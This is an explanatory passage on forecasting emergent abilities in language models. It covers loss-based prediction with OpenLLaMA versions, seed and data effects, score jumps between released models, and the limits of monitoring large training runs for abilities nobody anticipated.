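Pretraining loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers use more computation. Snell and colleagues found that OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had similar task scores when their pretraining losses were equal, even after fine-tuning. A developer can therefore forecast a larger model's loss, then use the relation between loss and task score in existing models to forecast its score.

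Forecasting works much better for abilities that smaller models already have. Snell and colleagues, for example, cite a forecast by OpenAI that covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute. If every available model performs at chance, however, their scores form a flat line that can't be used to predict where improvement will begin. The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval described in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* are easy to locate only after some models have passed them.

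A forecast based on loss also describes a typical run better than an individual one. In Zhao and colleagues' question-formation experiment, pretraining losses across seeds formed a single cluster, but test accuracies fell into two. A developer could therefore have predicted the loss correctly without knowing which rule the network would learn.

The relation between loss and task performance can change with the training data. OpenLLaMA V1 and V2 differ only in their training text, and V2 began to improve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than V1. To make the losses comparable, Snell and colleagues had to measure both on the same separate collection of text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter versions, they correctly predicted that V2 would begin to improve on MMLU before V1.

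### Jumps between released models

A jump in benchmark scores between two released models cannot be used to determine whether a transition was continuous or discontinuous, as the two OpenLLaMA versions also show. They have the same architecture and sizes, but the ability appeared at a different point because their training data differed. In Xu's comparison, attention sinks also developed at different rates in models with different data or architectures.

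Developers often change a model's size, data and training method together, and the test may also use different prompts, tools or amounts of computation. If one model scores 1% and its successor scores 60%, the score could have risen smoothly with each of these changes, or one of them could have caused most of the increase. Because two models give only the end points, researchers would have to change one factor at a time and train several models at intermediate settings to find out what happened in between.

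### Obstacles in the largest runs

A developer who trains the largest model only once cannot measure how outcomes vary between seeds, but can use fluctuations over time within the run instead. These are easiest to interpret at a constant learning rate, but the developer may be unwilling to change an expensive model's training schedule for this purpose. It would be cheaper to branch off from a few checkpoints and train each branch briefly at a constant learning rate.

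In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model learns from rewards for its own answers, so a change in the model also changes the data for the next update. More varied answers could make the rewards and gradients fluctuate more even if no state is losing stability. The usual formulas for early warning also assume that conditions change much more slowly than the network settles, which may not be true in this stage. Researchers could test a signal separately in each stage of training and set an alarm threshold for each, instead of reusing the one from pretraining.

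The hardest choice may be which examples to monitor. If a new ability affects one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 100 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one that would reveal it. Even if the set includes one, and the distance between outputs jumps to 0.64 on that prompt, the average rises by only 0.0064. Using more prompts would help, as would checking each prompt separately, but thousands of separate checks would produce more false alarms.

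Researchers can reduce this problem when they have a specific ability in mind, by choosing relevant prompts, fine-tuning smaller models or looking for a component that the ability requires. These methods don't work for an ability that nobody has thought of. Arnold and colleagues, Song and colleagues and Xu all analysed finished runs, while Snell and colleagues made their forecast for APPS, a task they had chosen in advance. None of these studies gave advance warning of a previously unknown ability.
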